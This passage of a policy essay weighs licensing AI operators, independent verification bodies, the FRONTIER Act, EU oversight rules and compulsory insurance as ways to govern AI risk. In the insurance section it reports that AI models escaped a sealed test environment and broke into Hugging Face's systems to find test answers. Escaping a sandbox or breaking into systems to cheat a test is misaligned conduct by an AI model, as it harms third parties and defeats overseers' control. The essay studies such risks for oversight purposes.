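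Sharma's best example of individual responsibility is the 1981 collapse of a walkway at the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City, which killed 114 people. An engineer had verbally approved an unsafe design change, assuming that a colleague would catch any mistake. He argued that each engineer was responsible only for his own part, but the professional conduct committee of the American Society of Civil Engineers ruled that the engineer whose seal approves the final design is responsible for all of it. AI projects also divide work among many people, so it could be valuable to make one named person responsible for the whole project. The Compact's digital signature would do the same for agents.

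The idea has had some attention outside law journals. Fordham University reports that a policy adviser mentioned Sharma's paper at a hearing of a US Senate Judiciary subcommittee. Suskind (2025), a surgeon, argues for a professional oath in *AI Engineers Need Their Own Hippocratic Oath. Here’s What It Should Say*. The security expert Bruce Schneier (2024) had "mixed feelings" in *Licensing AI Engineers*, seeing the appeal but doubting that it was feasible.

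Not all of these arguments apply to operators. Sharma traces harm to engineering decisions, citing the hundreds of AI tools that developers rushed out during the COVID-19 pandemic. Reviewers found basic errors in how developers had trained and tested these tools. A well-trained hospital operator could have declined to use such a tool but would have been unable to repair it.

A licence for engineers, however, would not cover the operator of the badly supervised website agent, who may never have trained a model. One reader of Schneier's post, Adrian Gropper, suggested professionalising the use of AI instead. Companies make drugs, and individual doctors are credentialed to decide which patient gets which drug. On that view, the operator is like the doctor. This fits general-purpose agents better, because their builders cannot foresee most of the tasks people will give them.

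### What European law requires of overseers

The EU's AI Act has the most developed legal rules on the competence of people who supervise AI, but it does not require them to hold a licence. Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, deployers of high-risk systems must assign oversight to people with the "necessary competence, training and authority" and support them. The article does not require an exam, a register or a minimum amount of experience, and leaves deployers free to organise their own staff.

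That is close to the American stunt contract, which also leaves the producer to find a qualified person. The word "authority" is a useful addition, because a junior employee might understand that a system was failing but have no power to turn it off.

The Act also places duties on the companies that supply the systems. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, a high-risk system must be designed so that its overseers can:

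- understand what it can and can't do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly;
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily;
- interpret its output correctly;
- disregard or reverse its output, or decide not to use the system at all;
- stop it safely.

These would make a reasonable syllabus for an operator's licence. Resisting automation bias would be the hardest part to teach, since a person can know about it and still give in to it at the end of a long shift. For systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces, the Act requires two competent people to confirm a match separately before the deployer acts on it, with exceptions for some police, migration, border and asylum work.

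Deployers must also suspend a system that they have reason to think presents a risk, report serious incidents, and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. The logs would help to show what a system had done, but a new employer would not learn from them that the operator had ignored three warnings in a previous job.

None of these oversight duties applied as of December 2026. The original date for the listed areas of use was August 2, 2026, but an amending law postponed it. Its official text, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), now sets these dates:

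| Rule | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Duty to support staff's AI literacy | February 2, 2025; weaker wording since July 27, 2026 |
| Oversight of systems in the listed areas of use | December 2, 2027 |
| Oversight of AI in products already under EU safety law | August 2, 2028 |

Systems on the market before the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030. The European Parliament's research note *AI Act* (2025) gives 2028 as the year the Act takes full effect.

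The literacy duty does apply, and it covers a much wider range of AI systems. Deployers must take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, but the amended text adds that they need not "guarantee any specific level of AI literacy of any individual". A licence is meant to guarantee exactly that, so European law moved away from licensing on this point in 2026. A supporter of licences could reply that a licence would fill a gap in the Act. Deployers must find competent people but have no agreed way to recognise them.

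### Who would form the guild

Stunt grading relies on people who know the work to judge those who want to do it. The coordinators on a New Zealand grading panel may later work with the candidate, and a performer they pass too easily could end up driving a car towards one of their friends. It is therefore usually in the coordinators' own interest to grade for safety.

AI operators do not have this reason to be strict. If an agent leaks a bank's records, the customers suffer most. The operator may lose a job, and other operators lose nothing except perhaps some of the profession's reputation. A guild of operators would have the usual temptation to keep newcomers out and protect existing members, without the fear of injury that helps keep stunt performers strict.

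Supporters of licensing rightly reply that many licences exist to protect third parties. States license pilots to protect passengers and people on the ground, and doctors to protect patients. Pilots are only a partial precedent, because they share the danger with their passengers. Doctors and structural engineers are better precedents, because their mistakes usually endanger other people rather than themselves.

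The reply shows that licensing can work without shared danger, but not that a guild can. State boards have legal powers to discipline doctors, but Sharma acknowledges that they often do so badly. They lack staff and money, and the public often regards their discipline as too slow, too secret and too soft. For AI engineers, Sharma would appoint equal numbers of practising and non-practising members to the board, and might give enforcement to a separate agency such as the Federal Trade Commission. These safeguards would matter at least as much for operators.

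Reputation may also be a weaker check here than in older professions. Another reader of Schneier's post argued that doctors and lawyers govern themselves fairly well because they do it locally, where members know one another and the public can see their work. AI developers are concentrated in a few places and can work in secret. Operators are scattered, but their work is just as hard to see, and two people who run agents for different banks may never meet.

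The other groups that could fill the guild's role have their own conflicts of interest. Developers know the systems best, but they also sell access to them, so they lose a customer whenever an operator fails the test. Deployers want their own staff to pass. RealistSec would have technical experts, lawyers, consumer specialists and ethicists write the test together. That is sensible for a written exam, but it would not supply anyone to watch a candidate supervise an agent for an afternoon, as an Australian coordinator watches a candidate fall six metres.

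A public board that issues and revokes licences is probably the most workable arrangement, with experienced operators as examiners and seats for people from the groups most likely to be harmed. The board would have trouble finding its first examiners, though, because nobody has operated powerful AI agents for the ten years that an Australian stunt coordinator must spend in the industry.

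## The case for certifying companies and AI systems instead

Only a handful of companies train the most powerful models, so certifying those companies or their systems would be much less work than examining operators in almost every occupation. Supporters also argue that it would do more for safety, because developers make many of the important decisions before any operator uses the system.

The developer of the unsupervised website agent could have trained it to ask before deleting anything, or to request a limited account when someone offered it the administrator password. That would have protected every customer, including those who had never thought about supervision, whereas training the operator better would have protected one website.

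There is also some safety work that operators cannot do. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) lists tasks for which only the developer of an advanced model could take primary responsibility, including checking the training data for security vulnerabilities, making the model resist jailbreaks (prompts that get round its safeguards) and monitoring its use for illicit requests. Through that monitoring, a developer might catch a fraudster who had passed the operator's exam.

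One reason for certifying people in film-making doesn't apply to AI. Producers often set up a new company for each film and wind it up afterwards, so the stunt coordinator carries the experience from one set to the next. An AI developer stays in business from one model to the next, and millions of customers may use the same model.

The argument is weaker when the harm depends on one customer's choices. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) points out that it is difficult to predict how people will use or misuse an AI system in different settings. An inspection might have caught the problem at the company that gave its website agent the administrator password, since an inspector could ask which passwords agents receive and who reviews their changes. RealistSec's company permits would allow such checks, but an operator in a hurry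 can still ignore the company's rules after the inspection.

### How independent verification would work

The best-developed proposals rely on independent verification organisations (IVOs), private bodies that a government approves to check AI developers or systems against safety standards. LawAI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, an essay from a legal research group, describes the approach before criticising it. In outline, it has four steps:

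1. The government decides what outcome it wants, such as a very low chance that a model helps someone to attack a power station.
2. It approves private organisations that can check for that outcome.
3. A developer goes to one of these IVOs, which examines it and certifies it if it meets the standard.
4. The certificate improves the developer's position if someone later sues over harm from the model.

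The government doesn't write the technical rules, because the companies understand their systems much better than legislators do, and fixed rules would soon become outdated. IVOs are supposed to be closer to the technology, and competition between them is supposed to keep their methods current.

The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield developed the idea under the name "regulatory markets". In Hadfield's version, developers must pay for oversight from a private regulator, and the government licenses the regulators and holds them accountable for safety.

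Dean Ball's "private governance" proposal is voluntary. A developer that opts in would have to meet a higher standard of care than the law otherwise requires. In return, it would be protected from tort claims (civil lawsuits over harm) when a customer misuses its model. Civil rights and consumer protection law would still apply. Several private bodies would compete on cost, technical standards and methods of checking, and a developer that disliked all of them could stay out and remain open to tort claims.

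That bargain should appeal most to rich companies, which have the most to lose from lawsuits. A reckless start-up with no assets would have less reason to join. Ball replies in part that the most dangerous new abilities are likely to appear first at the leading developers, and that smaller companies tend to adopt the leaders' practices.

Ball would certify the company rather than each model. Developers change their models almost weekly, so a certificate for one version could soon cover a product that nobody uses. Definitions of a powerful model also become outdated. Many thresholds that policymakers wrote before reasoning models appeared would have missed those models, although they were plainly among the most advanced. A review of the whole company could cover its research practices, security and the models it uses only internally.

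### The law in December 2026

American legislators have tried several versions of this model, and they differ most in what a developer gets from taking part.

California's SB 813 offered the largest incentive for certification. A developer could have earned a shield from tort liability by meeting the standards of a private organisation accredited by the state attorney general. Fathom, the nonprofit that turned Ball's idea into model legislation, backed the bill, which failed in the 2026 session, according to LawAI.

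The technology website Tech Jack Solutions reports that Virginia Governor Abigail Spanberger signed two bills on April 13, 2026 that direct a state commission to study whether a framework for independent verification organizations (IVOs) is feasible, but do not create one.

The Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-100* (2026) creates a pilot scheme that will run from October 1, 2027 to March 31, 2031. The Department of Consumer Protection may approve up to five IVOs under the scheme, which Fathom describes as voluntary.

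The pilot departs from the standard model at the first step by letting each applicant propose which harms it will check for, what level of each risk is acceptable and how to measure it. The department then decides whether to approve the applicant. Five IVOs could therefore use five different definitions of acceptable risk. That may be useful in an experiment, but it gives the verifiers a large part of the government's job.

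A Connecticut certificate will be useful to a developer only as evidence. Suppose a certified health chatbot recommends a dangerous dose and an injured patient sues. The developer may show the court that an IVO had checked the model for that kind of harm, but the patient may still win. The developer can't use the certificate against the attorney general or a state agency. It also loses the benefit if it acted recklessly, misled the IVO or failed to make a correction the IVO required. Similarly, a New Zealand film production can cite its coordinator's guild grade to support its case, but the grade doesn't settle the case.

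The department must evaluate the pilot by December 31, 2028, only 15 months after it starts. Few lawsuits involving certified models are likely to have reached a verdict by then, so legislators may have to decide on the scheme's future without knowing how courts treat the certificates.

### The FRONTIER Act

The federal bill would make verification compulsory for the biggest developers. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) on July 23, 2026, and the House referred it to two committees the same day, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). Its duties increase with the size of the company:

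| Class of developer | Who belongs to it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Anyone who has trained, or begun training, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations | Publish a report on each new model; report serious safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Large | Frontier developers with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI development spending over three years | Also publish a safety framework and hire an outside auditor each year to check compliance with it |
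| Very large | Frontier developers with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI development spending over three years | Also retain a licensed IVO for continuing assessment |

The annual auditor checks whether a company follows its own safety framework, while the IVO has the harder job of judging whether the framework is good enough. The bill's test is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. That leaves much to judgement, although the Commerce Department would set minimum requirements for the assessments.

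Suppose an IVO finds that a model's safeguards against requests about biological weapons are weak. It sends its report to the developer and to the department's Under Secretary for AI Security at the same time, so the developer can't withhold it. The developer has 14 days to tell the IVO what it will do, and the IVO has another seven to give its opinion on whether that is enough. Within 30 days of receiving the findings, the developer must send the Under Secretary a report that includes the IVO's opinion. If the IVO thinks a catastrophe is imminent, it must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary can then suspend the model or restrict its use.

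Even without an emergency, the IVO must report at least every six months, and it must have access to the company's staff, systems and unredacted records. A developer that breaks these rules faces a penalty of up to $1 million per day for each violation.

The bill addresses catastrophic risks, which must threaten to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a listed kind, such as help with a weapon or a cyberattack that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight. An agent that wipes one company's customer database falls far short of the threshold, so most of the everyday mistakes that an operator's licence would address are outside an IVO's task.

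The emergency powers come closer to regulating operators. An order could restrict a model's use by particular categories of people or for particular purposes. The Secretary could presumably keep a model available to hospital researchers while blocking it for everyone else, which would control who operates it without requiring an exam.

OpenAI has backed the idea of compulsory independent audits, CBS News reported in *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* (2026). Others in the industry objected to the auditing and data-sharing rules in an earlier draft of the bipartisan AI regulation bill, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Scott Franklin, one of the bill's sponsors, defends it as aimed only at "the handful of companies" that build the most advanced models, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte,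 Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

### Licensing the developer, or the AI itself

The campaign group ControlAI wants governments to license developers. Unlike a voluntary certificate, a licence would be required before a developer could start work. This requirement matters most for models that could do harm inside the company that built them, before any customer has access.

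The FRONTIER Act has a requirement that resembles a developer's licence. A large developer could not build or run a frontier model without filing a disclosure statement each year and paying a fee. But the statement lists the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts, so filing it would show only that the company had done its paperwork. The licence for IVOs is much more demanding, since an applicant must satisfy the Under Secretary that it is independent of the AI industry and that its methods are adequate.

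Real licences for developers would require officials to decide whether a company was safe enough to train a model, and supporters of IVOs doubt that officials know enough to do so. A government could instead make an IVO's approval a condition of the licence. The government would then depend heavily on the IVO's judgement, because a mistake could stop a safe company from operating or let a dangerous one continue.

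*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, a November 2026 essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlines measures with some features of a licence. Leading developers would have to assess their risks and accept outside testing, evaluators would work inside the companies, and the government could block risky training. The resident evaluators are the closest parallel to film-set practice, because the American stunt contract requires a qualified person to be present during the stunt. An evaluator on site could notice a rushed decision that would look orderly in a report six months later.

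Eric Bressman and colleagues have raised the possibility of licensing medical AI much as states license human practitioners. Their comparison treats the AI as the doctor, whereas Adrian Gropper's, in the previous section, treated the operator as the doctor and the AI as the drug.

The comparison is useful because a practitioner's licence covers a defined field of work. A hospital might first use a system only to suggest changes to blood pressure medicine, with a doctor approving each one, and let it act alone after a good record with several thousand patients. The Australian stunt grades work similarly, since a performer must spend time on background action before taking a high fall. Expanding an AI system's permitted work in stages would give a regulator far more evidence than a single test before release.

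The comparison with doctors has limits. A developer may update an AI system days after it passes an exam, whereas a doctor stays much the same. A fault in a widely used system could also harm patients in hundreds of hospitals on the same day, far more than one poor doctor could. Suspending the system's licence would stop every copy at once, but it would not punish the AI in any useful sense, so the financial loss would have to fall on the developer or the hospital. Licensing also depends on knowing what job the system does, and a general-purpose agent that both books flights and edits software has no obvious field of practice.

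### Who chooses and pays the verifier

LawAI's main objection to the IVO laws and bills is that developers would typically choose and pay the organisations that certify them. An IVO that delayed a profitable release by three months could lose the customer to a less strict one.

British drivers also choose and pay the garage that tests whether their car is roadworthy, and this works tolerably well. But a garage has hundreds of customers and can risk annoying one. The test is also standard, and a government examiner can recheck the same brakes. An IVO might have three or four customers, each providing a large share of its income, and would be judging risks that nobody knows how to measure well. Regulating only Franklin's "handful of companies" makes the law easier to enforce, but it also makes it easier for those companies to pressure the verifiers.

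The existing market gives some support to this worry. Many assessors are small and could easily become financially dependent on the AI companies they evaluate, according to Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI*. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Going pro* (2025) describes AI assurance, the checking of AI systems, as fragmented and largely ad hoc, and reports the case for making it a profession. A plan that avoids certifying operators may therefore end up certifying inspectors, although there would be far fewer of them.

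Defenders of the FRONTIER Act can point to several protections. IVOs would have to disclose their funding sources and show that they were independent. The Under Secretary could order a further assessment to check an IVO's findings, and the Government Accountability Office would report each year on whether the market was independent enough. An IVO would also lose its licence if the models it had verified turned out not to be safe enough, unless it had identified the problem and the developer had not adequately corrected it. This exception would give IVOs a strong reason to put their concerns in writing.

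However, the threat of losing a licence is weaker than it looks. Catastrophes are rare, so a lenient IVO might collect fees for years before anyone discovered its mistakes. If only two or three IVOs existed, the Under Secretary might also hesitate to close one and leave developers with nobody to assess them.

Companies choose and pay their financial auditors too, but *Independent Evaluations*, from the US government agency NTIA, notes that those auditors can be liable for false assurance. The FRONTIER Act would largely remove that risk for IVOs. Only people who were seriously injured, or representatives of those killed or seriously injured, could sue a licensed IVO over a catastrophe involving a model it had assessed, and they would have to prove wilful misconduct. Victims who lost only property could recover nothing from the IVO, even if it had lied in its report.

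Some immunity makes sense because a small organisation could not pay for a billion-dollar disaster, and few would take on the work without protection. But a cap on damages would address that while keeping the IVO partly liable. Immunity for deliberate dishonesty is hard to justify on any grounds.

Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, argues that the bill also needs truly independent verification and records that companies make as events happen, or oversight will begin too late. Without such records, a verifier who arrives in June can't easily find out why someone switched off a safeguard in February. In Ontario, by comparison, the stunt plan is prepared before the stunt.

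The simplest fix would be to make developers pay for verification without letting them choose the verifier. The government could collect a fee from each developer and assign it an IVO, changing the IVO every few years. This would sacrifice some of the competition that supporters of IVOs value, but verifiers could still compete to get and keep a licence. LawAI prefers compulsory liability insurance, because an insurer that misjudged a developer would lose its own money.

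Stunt work has always had the same conflict of interest. The coordinator's job includes telling the producer when a stunt is too dangerous, but the producer hires the coordinator, who may want to work for that producer again. Coordinators, however, know the performers and stand a few metres away during the stunt, whereas an IVO's staff would probably never meet the people harmed by a bad decision.

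A producer who replaces a cautious stunt coordinator with a more obliging one usually doesn't have to answer to a public authority. The verifier would have an advantage here, because if a developer changed its IVO after a bad report, the Under Secretary would already have a copy of that report.

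## The case for compulsory insurance as the gate

Supporters of compulsory liability insurance think an insurer has a much better reason than a verifier to check an AI developer properly. A verifier that passes an unsafe developer might lose its licence years later, but an insurer that makes the same mistake has to pay the claims. The insurer loses money if it charges a dangerous developer too little, and it can lose a safe developer to a competitor if it charges too much.

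Withholding insurance can stop an activity. In 2012, the United States and its European allies used sanctions to cut off insurance for tankers carrying Iranian oil. Nearly all major oil ports require ships to have cover for spills, collisions and injuries, so shipowners stopped taking the cargo and Iran's exports fell sharply. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, uses the case to argue that many businesses effectively can't do what they can't insure. But the sanctions worked because ports turned away uninsured ships. For insurance to work the same way with AI, a law would have to make someone turn away uninsured developers or operators.

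### Insurers as the verifiers

The most detailed recent proposal comes from Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, in the July 2026 LawAI essay that criticised IVOs. The government would set a minimum level of liability cover for developers of the most advanced models, and would check that insurers could pay claims and followed ordinary conduct rules. Insurers would judge the models. They could hire the same specialists an IVO would, or pay an outside firm to run the tests, but that firm would answer to a client that loses money if the tests are wrong.

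Insurers would set the premium from what they could observe before any loss, such as the computing power used in training, the results of safety tests and how widely the developer offered the model. They would charge more when they had little evidence, so a developer could save money by making its systems easier to examine. Policies would last a year and cover the whole company. Ordinary model updates would not need a new policy, but a new frontier training run or a decision to publish a model's weights would mean renegotiating the terms. A developer that could not afford its premium would have to slow down or change direction, and Weil regards that as the system working as intended.

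Weil's main historical example is Underwriters Laboratories, the American product tester. Fire insurers backed its creation in 1894 because they were paying for buildings that electrical faults had burned down. Manufacturers now pay for the tests, which looks like the conflict of interest that IVOs face. Weil argues that the conflict does less damage there because a product's buyers are usually the people it might hurt, so they want strict tests. But when an AI agent breaks into another company's network, the victim may never have bought anything from the developer.

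Several earlier proposals also made insurance compulsory. *Insuring Emerging Risks From AI*, a 2024 report by Weil and others, recommended requiring it for certain AI applications. Trout (2024) proposed a government programme in which developers would pay a risk-based fee for each training run above a threshold of computing power. According to CSIS, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio has called for compulsory insurance modelled on that for nuclear power.

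A mandate would also need liability law behind it. In comments on a draft report by a California working group on frontier AI, Weil and Arnold (2025) warned that insurance alone probably would not make companies pay for the harm they cause. A company that never has to compensate its victims has little reason to buy liability cover, and its insurer would have few claims to prevent.

These proposals mostly concern developers. A version for operators might work like car insurance. A deployer would need cover before its staff used a high-capability system, and the insurer could charge more for an untrained operator or refuse to cover one. Aviation insurers have long done something similar by making cover depend partly on the pilot's qualifications. But they can ask for a pilot's licence, just as a film insurer can ask for a pyrotechnician's, while an AI insurer would have to decide for itself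 what counted as a qualified operator.

### What insurers cover now

In March 2026, more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents was in policies that never mentioned them, according to *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a July 2026 report led by the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC). Insurers call this unintended cover "silent cover". The chief executive of Testudo, a start-up that sells AI insurance, told S&P Global that traditional underwriters were "silently covering a risk that they don't really understand".

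Both sources have a commercial interest. AIUC certifies and insures AI agents, and it employs the report's lead author, Cristian Trout. Rosanes notes in *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* that some people in the industry think the warnings are overstated for this reason. But insurers are acting as if they take the problem seriously. More than 60 American property and casualty insurers filed in 2026 to exclude AI from standard policies, and state regulators have approved over 80% of such requests.

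Some of the exclusions are very broad. W. R. Berkley's wording bars claims involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI. Suppose a customer slips on a wet shop floor, and their lawyer alleges that an AI scheduling tool had sent the cleaner home. The insurer could try to refuse the claim even if the tool had nothing to do with the fall. Other insurers may never use the exclusions they have filed. AIG has said it has no current plans to apply its own.

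Specialist policies are starting to fill the gap, with much lower limits than large companies can buy for familiar risks:

| Provider | Main losses covered | Limit or condition |
|---|---|---|
| Munich Re | An AI system performs worse than an agreed standard | The insurer and customer agree the standard in advance |
| Armilla AI | Poor performance, false outputs, regulatory violations | Up to $25 million per customer |
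| AIUC | Failures of AI agents | Up to $50 million per customer; the agent needs a certificate |
| AXA XL | Corrupted training data, infringement, breaches of the EU's AI Act | Only for companies developing or deploying their own generative models |

AXA XL's condition excludes companies that simply use a service such as ChatGPT, which probably includes most small businesses that use AI.

The leading developers can't buy enough cover either. OpenAI reportedly had up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks in October 2025, while Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion from its own funds to settle a single copyright case. If a law had required $2 billion of cover at that time, it might have shut both companies down because insurers lacked the capital, whether or not their models were safe.

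Developers might also satisfy such a law by using a captive, a subsidiary that insures its own parent company. OpenAI and Anthropic have reportedly explored setting up captives. A captive has no outside owner who loses money when it is too lenient, so a compulsory scheme would have to exclude captives or make them pass most of the risk to independent insurers.

### A certificate for the agent

AIUC comes closest to the rule that people wrongly attribute to film insurers, because it makes certification a condition of cover. It certifies against its own standard, AIUC-1, which concerns the security, safety and reliability of AI agents in businesses. To pass, an agent must reach set scores in tests that outside evaluators repeat every quarter. AIUC also revises the standard every quarter. The requirements on false outputs include citations that users can follow and filters that check whether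 the source material supports an answer. ElevenLabs, which makes AI voices, became a named policyholder in February 2026.

AIUC has a conflict of interest because it profits from both promoting the standard and selling the insurance. Fortune (2025) describes the company as set up to provide insurance, audits and certification together. Weil's argument offers some reassurance, because claims on badly tested agents would hurt AIUC's insurance business. A CSIS paper proposes instead that governments license IVOs, whose findings insurers could then use. Fathom, which promotes IVOs, sponsored the paper.

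The certificate applies to the agent, so an untrained operator could still run a certified agent badly. Hiscox's policy for Bectu's special-effects technicians, by contrast, depended on the technician's own grade.

It is unclear whether any insurer asks about an individual operator's training, since an insurer may well do so on a form that it doesn't publish. Beazley asks structured questions about AI governance as a condition of cover, and these might include training. A checklist from Chubb prompts companies to find out whether their policies cover employees' use of outside AI tools. Otherwise, the conditions that CSIS and the AIUC report describe mostly concern the system and the company's controls.

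The AIUC report recommends that underwriters ask who manages a company's AI risks and what powers, record and knowledge that person has. One suggested test is whether the person can explain the "rule of two", which says an agent should have at most two of three risky permissions: reading untrusted material, seeing private data, and communicating externally or making important internal changes. The website agent with the administrator password would break the rule if it also read messages from strangers, because one could trick it into copying or deleting customer records.

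This would be as useful for an operator to know as for a manager. But the recommended questions are about whoever manages the company's AI risks, and that person may never operate an agent.

### Pricing without a loss history

Underwriters usually estimate future claims from past ones, but AI has produced few claims they can use. The Lloyd's Market Association surveyed 144 people in the London insurance market in 2025 and reported that most answers rested on "views and opinions rather than data". In another survey of Lloyd's underwriters, nearly half thought their customers managed AI risks adequately. Yet only one in five businesses told the consultancy Deloitte that they had a mature system for governing autonomous agents. Adequate management is a lower standard than a mature system, but the difference suggests some underwriters were too optimistic.

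Known losses range from the 812 Canadian dollars it cost Air Canada when its chatbot invented a refund policy to Anthropic's copyright settlement, which was more than two million times as large. The length of task that AI agents can complete alone has also been doubling roughly every four months, so an insurance claim from two years ago concerns a much less capable system.

Weil replies that insurers covered satellites before anyone had a record of satellite losses, and nuclear reactors before any had melted down. Nuclear insurers initially expected about one serious incident per 400 years of a reactor's operation, while a government report from the same period estimated one per 20,000 years. According to the AIUC report, a later study found that the insurers' estimate was the right order of magnitude. Still, they could inspect a reactor that would change little by the following year.

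The AIUC report proposes frequent testing as a substitute for past claims data. Evaluators would measure how often an agent failed in ordinary use, then attack it to see how much damage it could do. The insurer would multiply the chance of a failure by its likely cost and by how much the company used the agent, then adjust for safeguards, the industry and the risk of many customers failing together. This seems workable for a refund chatbot, but it is harder for an agent whose operator can give it new tasks and permissions every day.

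The insurance law scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey, quoted by CSIS, argued in May 2026 that concerns about insuring AI "will prove to be either exaggerated or unwarranted". Existing policies already pay some AI claims, and Abraham and Sharkey expect a dedicated market to develop as it did for cyberattacks. That is plausible for ordinary losses, but very large losses create a different problem that better data would not solve.

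### When the loss is bigger than the policy

A hypothetical operator has a 1% chance each year of causing a $1 million loss, and a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a $10 billion loss. Its insurance pays up to $5 million per loss.

| Event | Chance per year | Loss | Expected harm per year | Expected insurance payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary accident | 1% | $1 million | $10,000 | $10,000 |
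| Catastrophe | 1 in 100,000 | $10 billion | $100,000 | $50 |
| Total | | | $110,000 | $10,050 |

The insurer expects to pay about 9% of the harm. It would add something for costs and profit, but would have no reason to charge for the other $9.995 billion of a catastrophe, since it would never have to pay that amount.

Even so, the policy is better than nothing. An uninsured operator with $200,000 in savings could lose only that amount, however great the damage, so the operator's own expected cost would be about $2,000 a year. Compulsory insurance would raise the cost of the same behaviour to at least $10,050, and a careful operator could try to reduce it.

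Suppose a safety measure costs $20,000 a year and halves both risks. It would prevent $55,000 of expected harm, so it would be well worth buying. But it would save the insurer only $5,025, and no sensible insurer would offer a larger discount than that. An operator who looked only at the premium would not buy it.

Weil accepts that premiums will not properly reflect extreme risks, but argues that many precautions reduce both large and small losses. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a sealed test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, apparently to find the answers to the test. Better containment would have prevented that break-in and might also prevent a far worse one.

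This reply works for cheap precautions. If the measure in the example cost $3,000, the saving on ordinary accidents would pay for it, and the protection against catastrophe would add no cost. The reply fails for expensive measures and for those aimed only at catastrophes. Halving the catastrophic risk alone would prevent $50,000 of expected harm but save the insurer only $25.

Weil would therefore also require insurers to disclose their risk assessments, hold them liable for false ones, and keep targeted public oversight of the extreme risks. The government would then need some of the technical expertise that insurance was supposed to make unnecessary.

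Small losses can also become a catastrophe for the insurer if they all happen at once. Suppose 10,000 operators like the one in the example each pay $10,050 for their policies. In an ordinary year, about 100 of them have a $1 million accident, and the $100.5 million in premiums just covers the claims. Then a fault in a model they all use costs each of them $1 million. Every claim is within the policy limit, but the insurer owes $10 billion, or about 100 years of premiums.

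This could happen because three companies supply the underlying models for more than 80% of business use. Some insurers respond by excluding faults in those models, which protects the insurer but leaves deployers without cover for a risk they can't control. The exclusion also leads to disputes after a loss, because without detailed logs nobody may be able to tell whether the model was faulty or the operator set it up badly.

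### Do insurers make people safer?

Insurance can make people less careful because someone else will pay for their mistakes, a problem economists call moral hazard. Insurers try to limit it by making customers pay part of each loss, charging careless customers more and requiring precautions. *Tort Liability and Governance for Artificial Intelligence* (Saunders-Medina, 2025) summarises a 2024 panel discussion in which speakers thought insurers could require proper documentation, testing and monitoring of AI.

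Trout argues in a post for the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) that insurance can even increase care where people had too little reason to take it. A fire-resistant roof also protects the house next door, but its owner gains nothing from protecting the neighbor. An insurer that covers the whole street does gain, so it has a reason to encourage better roofs.

Medicine provides one of the best examples. Rising premiums in the 1970s led American malpractice insurers and anaesthetists to pool confidential claims and use them to work out safer practices. Doctors who adopted these practices paid 15% to 25% less for insurance. Deaths fell from about 1 in 10,000 patients in the 1970s to 1 in 100,000 in the 1990s. Experts widely regard the project as a major cause, according to the AIUC report, though better equipment and training presumably helped too.

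Car insurers have also contributed to safety by funding the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, whose crash ratings encourage manufacturers to improve their designs. The risk of death or serious injury in a rollover was 27% lower in cars from model years 2010 to 2016 than in those from 1995 to 1999, and the AIUC report attributes much of the improvement to design changes that the ratings prompted. In both fields, the insurers paid for shared research. AI insurers have done little of this so far, and they have a commercial reason to keep their claims data to themselves.

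Cyber insurance is the closest comparison and the least encouraging. Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff studied it for lessons about AI and concluded in 2025 that it had largely failed as a form of regulation. According to CSIS's summary of their work, insurers competed on price and breadth of cover, asked policyholders shallow questions about security and did not consistently hold them to their answers. The ransoms insurers paid arguably financed further attacks.

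The AIUC report is more optimistic. It cites a German survey in which insured companies' cyber losses rose by about 70% over four years, while losses across the economy rose by 250%. However, companies that buy insurance may have been more careful to begin with. The report also notes that the best-performing quarter of large American cyber insurers paid out an average of 29% of their premiums in claims. This is weaker evidence, because insurers selected for their good results may have been lucky rather than skilful, and high prices or narrow cover would also keep that percentage low.

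Competition may explain part of the cyber insurers' failure. An insurer that questions applicants closely can lose customers this year, while the claims that would justify its caution may not arrive for a decade. An IVO faces much the same temptation to be lenient, although an insurer must eventually pay the claims. Weil concedes that this financial stake is enough only if the customer also bears part of each loss and the insurer has enough capital to pay the rest.

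### Sharing the largest losses

The main answer to the problem of huge losses comes from nuclear power. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, private insurers cover roughly the first $500 million of damage from an American reactor accident. The operators of all licensed reactors share about the next $13 billion, whichever reactor had the accident, with the government as the backstop to both layers.

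This arrangement would pay the whole $10 billion in the invented example. The private insurer's expected payment would rise from $10,050 to $15,000 a year, and the rest of the industry's members would expect to pay a total of $95,000. Together, they would have a financial interest in the full $110,000 of expected harm. If the members divided the bill equally, though, a careless company would pay no more than a careful one, so the members would need to check on each other.

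After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, nuclear companies set up an institute that accredits operators and sends experts from one plant to inspect another. A mutual insurer, which the companies own, charges less to those with good results. This is a rare case of insurance rewarding the training of people who run dangerous equipment. Serious incidents have since declined sharply.

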